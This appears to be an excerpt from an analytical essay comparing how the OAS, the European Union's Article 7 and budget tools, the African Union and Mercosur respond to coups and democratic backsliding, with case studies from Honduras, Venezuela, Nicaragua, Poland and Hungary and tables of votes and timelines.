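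Cassel has several answers. The constitution flatly forbids expelling a Honduran from the country. Congress accepted the resignation letter knowing that soldiers had forced its supposed author into exile that morning. The Supreme Court, not Congress, had the power to try a president for treason, and Congress gave Zelaya no hearing. Its decree relied in part on a power to replace an absent president, but Zelaya was absent only because the army had deported him. The decree did not cite Article 239, and if that article removed a president automatically, nobody would decide when a president had broken the rule, or on what evidence.

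The case against the removal is much stronger than the case for it, mainly because hardly anyone defended the deportation as lawful. In July 2011 a truth commission set up by Lobo's government called the removal a coup, though it also blamed Zelaya for the crisis. Cassel thinks the suspension would have been debatable under the OAS's founding treaty alone, since Congress replaced the president without violence. The Democratic Charter's wording is broader, and it requires foreign ambassadors to judge whether a country has broken its own constitution. In this case they took only hours to do so, despite a legal defence that looked serious.

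### Venezuela, 2002

The Charter's first real test, in Venezuela, ended before the General Assembly could meet. Early on 12 April 2002, after a day of deadly protests in Caracas, generals announced that President Hugo Chávez had resigned. A business leader, Pedro Carmona, took the presidency that afternoon and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. On 13 April the Permanent Council condemned the takeover and, under Article 20, called a special session of the Assembly for 18 April.

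Loyal soldiers, with large crowds in the streets, brought Chávez back early on 14 April. Palestini calls the Charter's part in this marginal at best, which seems right. He puts Chávez's absence at under 24 hours, but it was closer to two days. The Permanent Council had reacted within a day or so, about as fast as the Peace and Security Council does. But only the General Assembly can suspend a member state, and it would have met six days after the coup.

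### Venezuela from 2016

In December 2015 the opposition to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, won control of the National Assembly. The Supreme Court, which was loyal to Maduro, began to block the Assembly's laws. At the end of May 2016 the new OAS Secretary General, Luis Almagro, invoked Article 20 in a report on Venezuela. The Permanent Council agreed to hear the report in June but took no decision on it.

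Ten months after the report, the court went further and took over the legislature's powers. It partly reversed its ruling within days, after protests at home and abroad. On 3 April 2017, five days after the ruling, the Permanent Council declared an unconstitutional alteration, with 17 states in favour. On 26 April the Council called a meeting of foreign ministers, and Venezuela announced the same day that it would leave the OAS, which takes two years. The ministers met in Mexico in June and fell three votes short of adopting even a critical declaration.

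The members' votes on Venezuela and Nicaragua show how little the balance moved in one case and how far it moved in the other.

| Date | Country | What the members voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | Venezuela | Hearing Almagro's report | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 26 April 2017 | Venezuela | Calling the foreign ministers | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| 19 June 2017 | Venezuela | Ministers' declaration (failed) | 20 | 5 | 8 |
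| 5 June 2018 | Venezuela | Resolution pointing towards suspension | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 January 2019 | Venezuela | Rejecting Maduro's new term as illegitimate | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| 18 July 2018 | Nicaragua | Condemning the repression | 21 | 3 | 7 |
| 28 June 2019 | Nicaragua | Creating a commission of inquiry | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 June 2021 | Nicaragua | Condemning the arrest of candidates | 26 | 3 | 5 |
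| 12 November 2021 | Nicaragua | Declaring the election illegitimate | 25 | 1 | 7 |
| 19 August 2026 | Nicaragua | Calling the foreign ministers | 29 | 1 | 1 |

Maduro's critics had 19 or 20 votes every time, even as his government jailed opponents and held an election that most of the region thought fraudulent. He lost supporters, but most of them began abstaining, which protected him as much as voting no. The African Union's Peace and Security Council counts only the votes cast, so under its rule 19 to 4 would have been well over two-thirds. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the African rule, because some governments that abstained would have voted no if abstaining had not protected him.

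In April 2019 the Permanent Council accepted an envoy from Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom many governments recognized as interim president. Suspending Venezuela after that would have meant suspending Maduro's opponents. Guaidó had also cancelled Maduro's notice that Venezuela would leave the OAS, and the OAS accepted this. The opposition ended his interim government at the start of 2023, and nobody has represented Venezuela at the OAS since.

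American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. Venezuela is still legally a member, but its seat is empty, according to Diario Primicia's *OEA insta a Venezuela a nombrar un representante para retomar su participación* (2026). In September the current Secretary General, Albert Ramdin, asked Rodríguez's government to name a representative, and said it did not seem to be planning to. Maduro's removal came almost ten years after Almagro's first report, and the Charter played no part in it.

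### Nicaragua from 2018

Daniel Ortega had been president of Nicaragua for eleven years when protests broke out in April 2018. About 300 people died, by the United Nations' count. The OAS condemned the repression that July and set up a commission a year later, but Ortega's government refused to let it into the country. In November 2019 the commission found an alteration of the constitutional order that seriously damaged democracy, which is the test in Article 20, but no special session followed.

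By June 2021, when police were arresting Ortega's likely opponents in that year's election, 26 states, more than two-thirds of the members, were ready to condemn him. Ortega won in November with his main rivals in jail, and five days later the General Assembly declared that the election had no democratic legitimacy. It told the Permanent Council to assess the situation by the end of the month. On 19 November, Nicaragua gave notice that it was leaving the organization.

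The members therefore had about two years to suspend Nicaragua before its exit took effect, and they had shown twice that two-thirds of them would vote against Ortega, but they never voted on suspension. Perhaps not all 25 that condemned Nicaragua would have taken the larger step of suspending it. Suspension would also have had little effect, because Ortega was already giving up the country's seat.

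Nicaragua left the OAS in November 2023, and in July 2026 Ortega declared that the country would hold no more elections. On 19 August the Permanent Council voted to convene the region's foreign ministers. Brazil voted against and Mexico abstained, arguing among other things that Nicaragua was no longer a member, according to Europa Press' *El OEA convoca a los ministros de Exteriores a una reunión urgente* (2026). The Council relied on the founding treaty's rules for urgent problems because Article 21 of the Democratic Charter does not apply to a country that has left.

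The Council took another five weeks to set a date for the meeting. In the meantime, Nicaragua approved a reform that bans parties opposed to the government from elections, according to CR Hoy's *OEA convoca reunión extraordinaria para analizar acciones contra Nicaragua* (2026). The meeting was on 2 October, more than ten weeks after Ortega's speech. La Razón de México's *En resolución, OEA exige elecciones libres en Nicaragua* (2026) reported that only seven of the 34 countries sent their foreign ministers. The delegates unanimously demanded free elections and the release of political prisoners, but imposed no sanctions. They gave a follow-up group 90 days, until the end of December, to make recommendations.

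### Does the Charter mainly protect presidents?

Critics have long said that the Charter does more for presidents than for the legislatures and courts that are supposed to check them. The text partly supports this criticism. Only a "government" can ask for help under Article 17, and under Article 18 the government has to agree before a mission can visit. A parliament that a president has just shut down cannot call a meeting under Article 20 either, so it has to persuade a foreign government or the Secretary General to call one.

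Ambassadors appointed by presidents and prime ministers then decide. Palestini and Martinelli (2023), in *Enforcing peoples' right to democracy*, describe this as a source of "executive bias". They compared coups, takeovers by sitting leaders and electoral frauds between 2001 and 2020, and found that an active Secretary General working with civil society groups was not enough to get the Charter enforced. Enforcement required pressure from the United States, supported by Mexico and Brazil.

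Palestini counted 38 political crises that came before the OAS in the Charter's first twenty years. Members enforced the Charter in slightly more than half of them. In nine of the cases the OAS was trying to undo something that had already happened, and it reached its goal in roughly three: Chávez's return in 2002, the restoration of elections in Honduras, and the defence of President Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2008. All three began with a threat to a sitting president, and he considers only the Bolivian case a clear success.

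The OAS's effort in Peru in 2022 ended in embarrassment. President Pedro Castillo, who was facing impeachment, asked for help under the Charter in October, and the Permanent Council sent a high-level group. On 1 December the group recommended a truce between Castillo and Congress. Six days later Castillo tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree, and Congress removed him within hours.

Presidents cannot count on the Charter, though. *25 años defendiendo la democracia* (Ratzlaff, 2026) lists four leaders removed by their own armed forces since 2001: Chávez, Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti in 2004, Zelaya, and Morales in 2019. Only Zelaya's removal led to a suspension. Legler notes that the United States did not support using the Charter for Aristide. When Morales was removed, the OAS's own auditors had just reported serious irregularities in his re-election.

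The Charter's defenders say that suspension is the last resort and that the earlier steps can prevent a takeover. Their best example is Guatemala in 2023. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, unexpectedly reached the presidential runoff and won it on 20 August. Prosecutors had already persuaded a judge to suspend his party. They later raided the electoral authority, seized its tally sheets and, on 8 December, argued that the election was void.

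The OAS was in Guatemala throughout. Its observers had watched both rounds of voting, so they could contradict the claims of fraud with their own evidence. The outgoing president, Alejandro Giammattei, invited Almagro to follow the handover, and the Permanent Council met repeatedly to discuss the case. On the day the prosecutors declared the election void, Almagro's office described their action as an attempted coup. On 14 January 2024 Congress delayed the inauguration for hours. Almagro and visiting foreign dignitaries publicly demanded that it go ahead, and Arévalo took office just after midnight.

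In this case the OAS acted before anyone had seized power, and the attempt failed. It is harder to say how much the OAS contributed to that failure. Indigenous organizations had blocked roads across the country for weeks from early October. The United States had restricted visas for about a hundred members of Guatemala's Congress, and the country's highest court had ordered that the elected president take office. The observers' evidence probably made all of these actions easier to justify, but the protesters and the court might well have prevailed without it.

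Guatemala is also only a partial answer to the objection. Prosecutors and judges were attacking a president-elect, and the sitting president, Giammattei, was no ally of Arévalo but still let the OAS in. Articles 18 and 24 require the government's consent for missions and election observers. Ortega kept the commission out in 2019, and the OAS had no quick way to overrule him. Preventive missions can therefore help when the threat comes from a part of the state other than the presidency, or when a president still cares enough about appearances to allow one. In July 2026 a high-level OAS mission went to Bolivia to promote dialogue, and the government there was also willing to receive it.

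## Why have the European Union's Article 7 proceedings taken years?

The European Union has opened two Article 7 cases, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. The other governments never voted in either case on whether the accused state was putting democracy at risk. Poland's case ended after more than six years, once Polish voters had changed their government. Hungary's case is still open, almost eight months after Hungarian voters changed theirs.

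Article 7 sets no deadline for any step, and the governments that have to vote often need something from the government they would be judging. When the Union has used the Court of Justice or its budget instead, it has acted within weeks or months.

### Three stages

Article 7 protects the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. The 26 governments other than the accused one decide cases in up to three stages.

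| Paragraph | What the governments decide | Who can propose it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1) | There is a clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the states, the European Parliament or the Commission | Four fifths of the ministers in the Council (21 of 26), with Parliament's consent |
| 7(2) | There is a serious and persistent breach | A third of the states or the Commission | All the other heads of government, with Parliament's consent |
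| 7(3) | The state loses certain rights, such as its vote in the Council | Possible only after a finding under 7(2) | A qualified majority: 19 of 26 states, with 65% of their population |

In the first vote, on whether there is a clear risk of a serious breach, an abstention in effect counts as a no, so six reluctant governments can block the finding. In the second vote, on whether a serious breach exists, only an actual no vote can block the decision.

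Ministers must hear the accused government before they find a clear risk. They can also send it recommendations, again by a four-fifths vote. They are not obliged to finish and can hold hearings indefinitely. The heads of government could skip this stage and find a serious breach directly, but Parliament cannot propose that.

The EU can impose penalties under Article 7 only after the other member governments unanimously find a serious and persistent breach of EU values, so one friendly government can protect an accused state. Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán promised in July 2017 that Hungary would use every legal means to defend Poland, and Poland said in September 2018 that it would vote against sanctions on Hungary.

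In 2016 Kim Lane Scheppele, a constitutional scholar at Princeton, suggested acting against Hungary and Poland at the same time so that neither could vote on the other. But the treaty takes the vote away only from "the Member State in question", and EU governments never tried her idea. Poland stopped protecting Hungary when Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023. A month later, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, promised to veto any punishment of Hungary.

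Because of this mutual protection, hardly anyone expected the cases to end in penalties. But that protection cannot explain why the cases stalled at the first stage. In Poland's case, Hungary had one of the 26 votes at that stage and would have needed five other governments to join it in blocking a finding.

### Austria, 2000

That first stage did not exist when Austria's far-right Freedom Party, led by Jörg Haider, came second in the election of October 1999. Haider had once praised the Nazi regime's employment policy. On 31 January 2000, while the party was negotiating a coalition with Austria's conservatives, the other 14 member governments announced that if it entered government, they would hold no bilateral political meetings with Austria, receive its ambassadors only for technical business and back no Austrian candidates for posts in international organizations. The measures took effect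 on 4 February, the day the coalition took office.

The 14 governments could move so fast because each was deciding only about its own diplomacy. The Union itself took no action, and Austrian ministers kept their seats and votes in the Council. Article 7, which had come into force less than a year earlier, at the time covered only a serious and persistent breach, which Austria had not committed.

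The Freedom Party stayed in government, though Haider soon gave up the party leadership. Even many Austrians who disliked him resented the measures, and the government threatened to hold a referendum on them. In July the 14 governments asked the president of the European Court of Human Rights to choose three experts to examine Austria's record. The experts reported on 8 September that the Austrian government was respecting European values. They also found that the measures had stirred up nationalist feeling and would do more harm than good if they continued. The 14 governments lifted the measures on 12 September, after just over seven months.

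The experts recommended a way to warn and monitor a state before it committed a breach. The governments added one in the Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001 and in force from 2003. The Union could now formally find a clear risk of a breach, but it first had to hear the accused state and get four fifths of the other governments to agree.

The Austrian case also made governments wary of judging each other. Diplomats and scholars often mention this wariness, but it is hard to say how much it still mattered by the time of the Polish and Hungarian cases. Austria was an odd precedent for those cases because the 14 governments punished the choice of a coalition partner before the new government had done anything.

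### Poland, 2015 to 2024

Almost immediately after taking office in Poland in November 2015, the Law and Justice party refused to seat three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws. It later refused to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings.

The Commission, which proposes and enforces the Union's laws, responded within two months. But it used its own 2014 procedure, which calls for a dialogue with the government before anyone turns to Article 7. José Manuel Barroso had called the article a "nuclear option" when he was head of the Commission, and the dialogue was meant to be a milder step. The Commission sent Poland four sets of recommendations during the dialogue, which lasted from January 2016 to December 2017. In that time, Law and Justice took control of the Tribunal and passed laws to remake the Supreme Court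 and the council that nominates judges.

On 20 December 2017, the European Commission asked EU ministers to determine that there was a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law by Poland. The ministers held three hearings in 2018 and then none until June 2021. The pandemic explains only part of that gap, since it did not begin until 2020.

Law and Justice lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and Tusk's government took office on 13 December. In February 2024 it presented a plan to restore the courts' independence, and on 29 May the Commission withdrew its request, which closed the case. Most of the plan had not yet become law. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, later sent key bills for review to the Constitutional Tribunal, one of the bodies they were meant to reform.

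### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Orbán returned to office in May 2010 with a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution without opposition votes. The European Parliament criticized the resulting changes in detail in July 2013 but did not invoke Article 7. The Commission brought cases over individual laws but never proposed an Article 7 case against Hungary.

Party politics contributed to the delay. Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance with the most seats in Parliament and the most influence in the Commission. EPP leaders preferred to keep Orbán in the alliance, where they thought they could restrain him. The EPP suspended Fidesz only in March 2019, and Fidesz left two years later.

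On 12 September 2018 Parliament voted by 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions, to ask ministers to find a clear risk that Hungary would seriously breach the EU's values. The request needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Hungary argued before the Court of Justice that Parliament should have counted the abstentions, which would have defeated the request. The Court rejected this argument in June 2021.

Austria and Romania each chaired the Council for six months without holding a hearing. Finland held the first in September 2019, a year after Parliament's vote. Ministers held another that December, then paused for 18 months. During that pause, Orbán's government began ruling by emergency decree under a "state of danger" that lasted six years, until May 2026, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026).

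By November 2025 ministers had held nine hearings on Hungary but, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee points out, had never sent it any recommendations. Sophie Wilmès, a member of the European Parliament and former Belgian prime minister, complained that the hearings had changed nothing in Hungary, where conditions kept getting worse. In July 2025 the Commission reported that Hungary had made no progress on any of the Commission's main 2024 recommendations except one, according to the European Parliament (2025).

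On 25 November 2025, the European Parliament voted by 415 to 193 to ask the Commission and the member states to move to the second stage. Its summary of the resolution, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, calls Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" and blames the Council and the Commission for failing to act. Parliament also objected to unlabelled AI-generated videos that misled voters before Hungary's 2026 election, including deepfakes on accounts close to Orbán's party. The member states did not take up the request before the election.

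In Hungary's election on 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) records that Orbán conceded defeat after 16 years in power and that Magyar took office on 9 May.

The two cases took very different amounts of time to open.

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Government took office | 16 November 2015 | 29 May 2010 |
| Article 7 case opened | 20 December 2017 | 12 September 2018 |
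| Wait before opening | 2 years 1 month | 8 years 3 months |
| Vote on clear risk | None | None |
| New government | 13 December 2023 | 9 May 2026 |
| Case closed | 29 May 2024 | Still open in December 2026 |
| Time open | 6 years 5 months | Almost 8 years 3 months so far |
| Time since the accused government took office | 8 years 6 months | More than 16 years so far |

### Why ministers never voted on clear risk

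Supporters of a vote on Hungary could not be sure of getting the 21 governments they needed. If they had lost, Orbán could have presented the result as an acquittal, whereas an open case kept some pressure on him. Each government that took its six-month turn chairing the Council could also leave the vote off the agenda and let the next one decide. Hungary itself held the chair in the second half of 2024.

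Governments also needed Orbán's cooperation on other matters. The Union needs unanimity for sanctions on Russia and for much of its foreign policy, and Hungary repeatedly held up decisions on Ukraine. Parliament complained in its 2025 resolution that Hungary was using its veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. Ministers who wanted Hungary's agreement on sanctions therefore had good reason to postpone a dispute about Hungarian judges.

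Governments also had little to gain from a finding of clear risk, because it carries no penalty and a single ally of Hungary could block the penalties at the third stage. Eunews (2025) quotes Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the case in Parliament, as blaming the "lack of decisive action" for the continuous erosion of Hungarian democracy. A finding alone probably would not have stopped it. In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum, and Orbán's government still did not comply. But recommendations agreed by four fifths of the governments would have given Hungary a specific list to answer, which nine hearings did not.

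### Court orders

The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice without asking the other governments. Such a case normally lasts a year or more, but the Court can order a state to suspend a law in the meantime if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm.

In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. The change took effect on 4 July and threatened to remove 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf. The European Commission took Poland to the EU Court of Justice on 2 October. Seventeen days later, before hearing the government's side, the Court of Justice's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the law and let the judges return. The judges were back at work within days. In November the Polish parliament passed a law reinstating them, seven months before the Court of Justice gave its final judgment.

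Hungary had done something very similar in 2012, when it cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 and removed about a tenth of the judiciary. The Commission did not ask for an interim order that time. The Court ruled against Hungary in November 2012, ten months after the law took effect, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts, and most of the judges never got their old jobs back. The early order in the Polish case seems to explain much of the difference in outcome, though the countries differed in other ways and Gersdorf had kept coming to work in defiance of the law.

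An interim order works less well if the government ignores it. In July 2021 the Court told Poland to stop the work of its Disciplinary Chamber, a new body that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland did not comply, and in October the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day, later halved. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted more than €500 million from Poland's EU funds. Poland's parliament abolished the chamber in July 2022, a year after the order, but replaced it with another that the Commission also considered inadequate.

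Until recently the Commission also had to identify a specific rule that a government had broken, such as a directive on equal treatment. That changed on 21 April 2026, when the full Court ruled on a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see or read about homosexuality and transgender people. Wahl reports that the Court found a breach of Article 2 itself for the first time. It limited such findings to "manifest and particularly serious" breaches. The ruling gives the Commission a way to enforce the Union's values without the votes that Article 7 requires. But it came almost five years after Hungary passed the law and nine days after Orbán lost the election, so this route will be quick only if the Commission sues early and asks for interim orders.

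### Money

The budget conditionality regulation lets ministers withhold money from a member state when its breaches of the rule of law threaten the Union's budget. Ministers decide by qualified majority, so one or two of that state's allies cannot block a decision. They have one month to decide after the Commission proposes a measure, or three at most.

The Commission opened the first case, against Hungary, on 27 April 2022. In September it proposed suspending €7.5 billion, citing corruption and irregularities in public contracts. Ministers suspended about €6.3 billion on 15 December, 232 days after the case opened.

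This figure leaves out a long wait before the case began. The regulation took effect in January 2021, but Hungary and Poland had threatened to block the Union's whole budget over it. To get their agreement, the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court had ruled on whether it was legal. The Court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission announced the Hungarian case two days after Orbán's re-election that April. The first decision came almost two years after the regulation took effect.

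While the case was running, Hungary offered 17 reforms and set up an Integrity Authority to monitor public contracts. In the December bargain, it also stopped blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, and ministers suspended less money than the Commission had proposed. Hungary has since permanently lost some of the suspended money, beginning with about €1 billion at the end of 2024.

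The EU froze larger sums under other rules, which make payments from the development and pandemic recovery funds depend on conditions such as independent courts. Including the €6.3 billion, about €28 billion for Hungary was frozen at the end of 2022. The Commission can withhold or release these larger sums without a vote by ministers, so the freeze is quick to apply but open to bargaining.

In May 2023 Hungary gave more powers to its National Judicial Council, a body of judges that is supposed to check political influence over the courts. On 13 December the Commission released up to €10.2 billion in return. The next day, EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks, but he left the room so that the others could agree. Parliament sued the Commission, suspecting that it had rushed the release to buy off Hungary's veto, according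 to Telex's *EP condemns Hungarian government's "deliberate and systematic efforts"* (2025). The Commission maintained that Hungary had met the conditions for that part of the money.

The judicial reform proved weaker in practice than on paper. In June 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee wrote that the judges' council still could not make full use of its right to be consulted on laws about the courts. But the European Parliament was not ready to cut off all of Hungary's EU funds, and in November 2025 it rejected a Green amendment calling for a freeze on up to 100% of them, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary over respect for fundamental values*.

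Poland had even more money at stake. The government before Donald Tusk's abolished the Disciplinary Chamber partly to obtain its recovery money, but never satisfied the Commission. On 29 February 2024, eleven weeks after Tusk took office, the Commission decided that Poland could access up to €137 billion.

The Union's responses compare as follows. The time in each row runs from the starting event given, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

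| Response | Starting event | First binding step | Time | What the government conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic measures by 14 governments, Austria | Warning, 31 January 2000 | 4 February 2000 | 4 days | Little; the Freedom Party stayed in office |
| Interim order, Poland's Supreme Court | Commission's application, 2 October 2018 | 19 October 2018 | 17 days | Reinstated the judges |
| Budget conditionality, Hungary | Commission's first letter, 27 April 2022 | 15 December 2022 | 232 days | An Integrity Authority and other anti-corruption reforms |
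| Article 7, Poland | Commission's request, 20 December 2017 | None | Closed after 6 years 5 months | Nothing clearly due to Article 7 |
| Article 7, Hungary | Parliament's request, 12 September 2018 | None | Still open | Nothing clearly due to Article 7 |

The faster tools are narrower than Article 7. A court order deals with one law at a time, and the budget regulation applies only to breaches that affect the Union's money fairly directly. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee lists 13 areas in the Article 7 case, from elections and the media to surveillance and Roma rights, some of which no other procedure covers.

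### Closing the Hungarian case

Magyar's government told the other ministers on 26 May 2026 that it wanted to work closely with the Union. Three days later, the head of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that Hungary could receive €10 billion in recovery money and €6.4 billion in development funds if it carried out the necessary reforms. The government described its plans in more detail on 16 June, but the ministers did not close the case.

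Poland's case closed less than six months after the country's change of government. The Commission had opened it and could withdraw its request by its own decision. Hungary's case has already taken longer, partly because Parliament opened it and needs a two-thirds majority to end it. *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) puts that majority at 480 of the 719 members, though abstentions would lower the number if Parliament counts votes as it did in 2018. The EPP has 184 members, and the conservative and far-right groups that have always opposed the case have almost 200. Together they would still need about a hundred votes from the Socialists and the liberals.

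Poland's experience is another reason for the wait. According to Wahl, the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele argued in May 2026 that the Commission had released Poland's money too quickly, and that Hungary should get its funds only when new laws were passed and applied. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee made a similar case against a decision in June. It also noted that the new government, like the old one, has a two-thirds majority and could change the constitution alone, so lasting safeguards could not depend on its self-restraint.

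In July the new majority amended the constitution to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, and limit members of parliament to three terms. The amendment also brought back a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms. Supporters see these changes as necessary repairs, since Orbán's party had filled the institutions with loyalists. But removing judges through an age limit is uncomfortably close to what the Union had objected to in Hungary in 2012 and in Poland in 2018. The new limit is at least higher than the earlier ones, and it came with the return of powers that the Constitutional Court had lost.

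Two groups from Parliament visited Budapest in October. According to Népszava's *Brüsszel feloldaná a magyar uniós pénzek egy részét* (2026), Daniel Freund, a German Green, found that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions for the money but that it was unclear how they would work in practice. He thought it was too early to close the Article 7 case. Wilmès led the mission assessing the case itself. Budapest Business Journal's *EP Vice President Welcomes Hungary’s Reforms, Says Concerns Remain* (2026) reported that she found the changes encouraging but had reservations about the term limits for lawmakers. She also hoped a new electoral law would make two-thirds majorities rare.

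Strik's checklist for closing the case includes repealing the 2021 law on homosexuality that the Court ruled against in April. When Genovese wrote, the government had neither repealed the law nor promised to. Strik expected to finish the report in early 2027. In December Euronews reported that the Socialists were demanding further reforms, and that the question had become tied to bargaining over who would hold Parliament's top posts for the second half of its term.

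### Is Article 7 a political weapon?

Orbán's government always said that the case was political. Before the 2018 vote, Orbán told Parliament that its majority wanted to punish Hungary for refusing to accept migrants. His supporters also argued that Hungarians had given him four large majorities in a row, that "values" are too vague to judge a country by, and that members of a rival party should not act as prosecutors. The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Reignites Article 7 Offensive in Political War on Hungary* (2025) complained that Parliament was pursuing Hungary while current and former EU officials were under investigation for corruption.

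Hungarian government representatives were openly hostile to a European Parliament delegation in April 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *LIBE’s fact-finding delegation in rule of law visit met with hostility* (2025). The Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's government had created to investigate foreign influence, called the visit "hypocritical", according to Hungary Today's *Sovereignty Office Fires Back at EU Committee’s “Hypocritical” Visit* (2025).

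The usual reply is that Hungary accepted these values when it joined the Union, and that winning an election does not entitle a government to dismantle the checks on its power. Critics can also cite rulings by judges, who do not run for election. In February 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had violated freedom of expression when it refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, an independent radio station. Such rulings are a fairly good answer to the complaint about vagueness because they concern particular laws and decisions.

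Orbán's defeat gave his defenders a better argument. The European Parliament had called Hungary an electoral autocracy, yet he lost an election with 79% turnout and conceded. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee answers that an opposition victory doesn't make unfair conditions fair, and cites public media that served the ruling party and state money spent on campaigning. The result shows that Orbán could be voted out, but not that his opponents had an equal chance, which was what most of the complaints about elections concerned.

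The charge of partisanship is stronger on timing. *Brussels Abuses Its Power, Fidesz-KDNP Lawmakers Take Action* (Magyar Nemzet, 2026) reports that Fidesz and its allies demanded that Parliament end the case at once, seventeen days after the election. The centre-right EPP Group soon also called for an end to the case in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, arguing that Hungary was no longer breaching the Union's values. Magyar's party belongs to the EPP, and Genovese reports that the group wants to give it a political victory. Sandro Gozi, a liberal member, warned that closing the case without real changes would make it look like "just a political decision."

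Party loyalty has affected the case from the beginning, though for most of Orbán's time in office it protected him. Fidesz belonged to the EPP throughout the eight years before Parliament acted. By the 2018 vote the group had split, and most of its members who took a side voted against him.

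## Why are some organizations faster than others?

The African Union usually suspends a country about two days after a coup, while EU ministers have gone more than eight years without voting on Hungary, where the problem is democratic backsliding. No country has had a successful coup while it belonged to the EU, so there is no record of how quickly the EU would respond to one. A fairer comparison is between the EU's handling of Hungary and the African Union's treatment of leaders who keep themselves in power.

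### The type of event

*The African Union's Prohibition of Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (Nyinevi and Fosu, 2023) reviews how the Union applied its rules and sanctions between 2001 and 2022. The Union applied sanctions consistently after coups and other violent takeovers, but not consistently when leaders refused to leave after losing an election, or manipulated the constitution to win an election or extend their time in office.

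*Africa’s power grabs are rising*, in The African Mirror, reports that the African Union enforced its sanctions after 17 of 20 coups. The Union's response to the four leaders who refused to leave office after losing an election was mixed, and the article found no direct response in the six cases of constitutional manipulation.

All thirty cases came before the same organization, so its wealth, size and voting rules cannot explain why it punished 85% of the coups and none of the constitutional changes. The OAS similarly suspended Honduras but never Venezuela.

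The study measures whether the Union enforced its sanctions, not how long it took, and two of its groups are very small. It is also debatable how consistently the Union responds to leaders who refuse to accept that they lost an election. The Institute for Security Studies sees "near consistency" in these cases, as well as in coups. The Union supported the effort to remove Laurent Gbagbo in Ivory Coast in 2010, and it refused to recognize Yahya Jammeh in The Gambia after his defeat in 2016. But a briefing paper, *Unconstitutional Changes of Government*, points out that Gbagbo faced stronger sanctions than Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, although both had refused to admit a clear defeat.

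The African Union's record on term limits is harder to defend. The Wilson Center says the Union treats "constitutional coups" more gently than military ones, and cites the Central African Republic as an example. In July 2023, the month of Niger's coup, voters there approved a referendum that let President Faustin-Archange Touadéra stay beyond two terms. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé reset his term limits by referendum in 2020, which set off widespread unrest, but the Union did not suspend the country until soldiers overthrew him in 2021.

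Coups are easy to recognize, which explains part of the difference, but not all of it. President Saied's self-coup in Tunisia was just as easy to date, yet the African Union never suspended the country.

### The rules

| | African Union | Organization of American States | European Union, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Any member state or the head of the Commission | Any member state or the Secretary General | A third of the states, the Commission or, for the first stage only, Parliament |
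| Who decides on suspension | The 15-member Peace and Security Council | All the members, in a special session | All the other governments |
| Votes needed | Consensus or, failing that, two-thirds of the votes cast | Two-thirds of all members | Unanimity that a serious breach exists, then a qualified majority for the penalty |
| Must diplomacy come first? | Yes on paper, but the Council rarely waits | Yes | The accused government must have a chance to answer |
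| What a case costs the other members | Usually little | Little directly, though lenders may react | Potentially a lot, since the accused government can veto sanctions and other joint decisions |

These differences all help the African Union act faster, but most of them explain delays of days rather than years. Waiting for diplomacy to fail delayed the OAS by only three days in the case of Honduras. A high voting threshold can discourage governments from trying to suspend a member, but none of the cases against Nicaragua, Poland or Hungary stalled because a suspension vote failed.

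Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, suspended Paraguay within a week in 2012, although its rules look slow. Under its Ushuaia Protocol of 1998, the members must first hold consultations, and then all of them except the accused must agree to act. *Questioning Paraguay's Suspension from MERCOSUR* points out that the protocol does not even define a breach of the democratic order. It helped that only three governments had to agree, but the Union of South American Nations (Unasur), which had twelve members, suspended Paraguay on the same day.

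An organization's speed seems to depend more on what the other members stand to lose by acting than on its voting rule. The African Union can bar a junta's ambassador with little other disruption, but it hesitated over Chad, where the other members had something to lose. While EU governments were judging Hungary, they needed its vote on other matters.

### Working habits

Friendship among ambassadors may also speed up decisions. Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors at the African Union, the OAS, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). She wanted to know why the European Union, the richest of the four, took the longest to set up peace operations.

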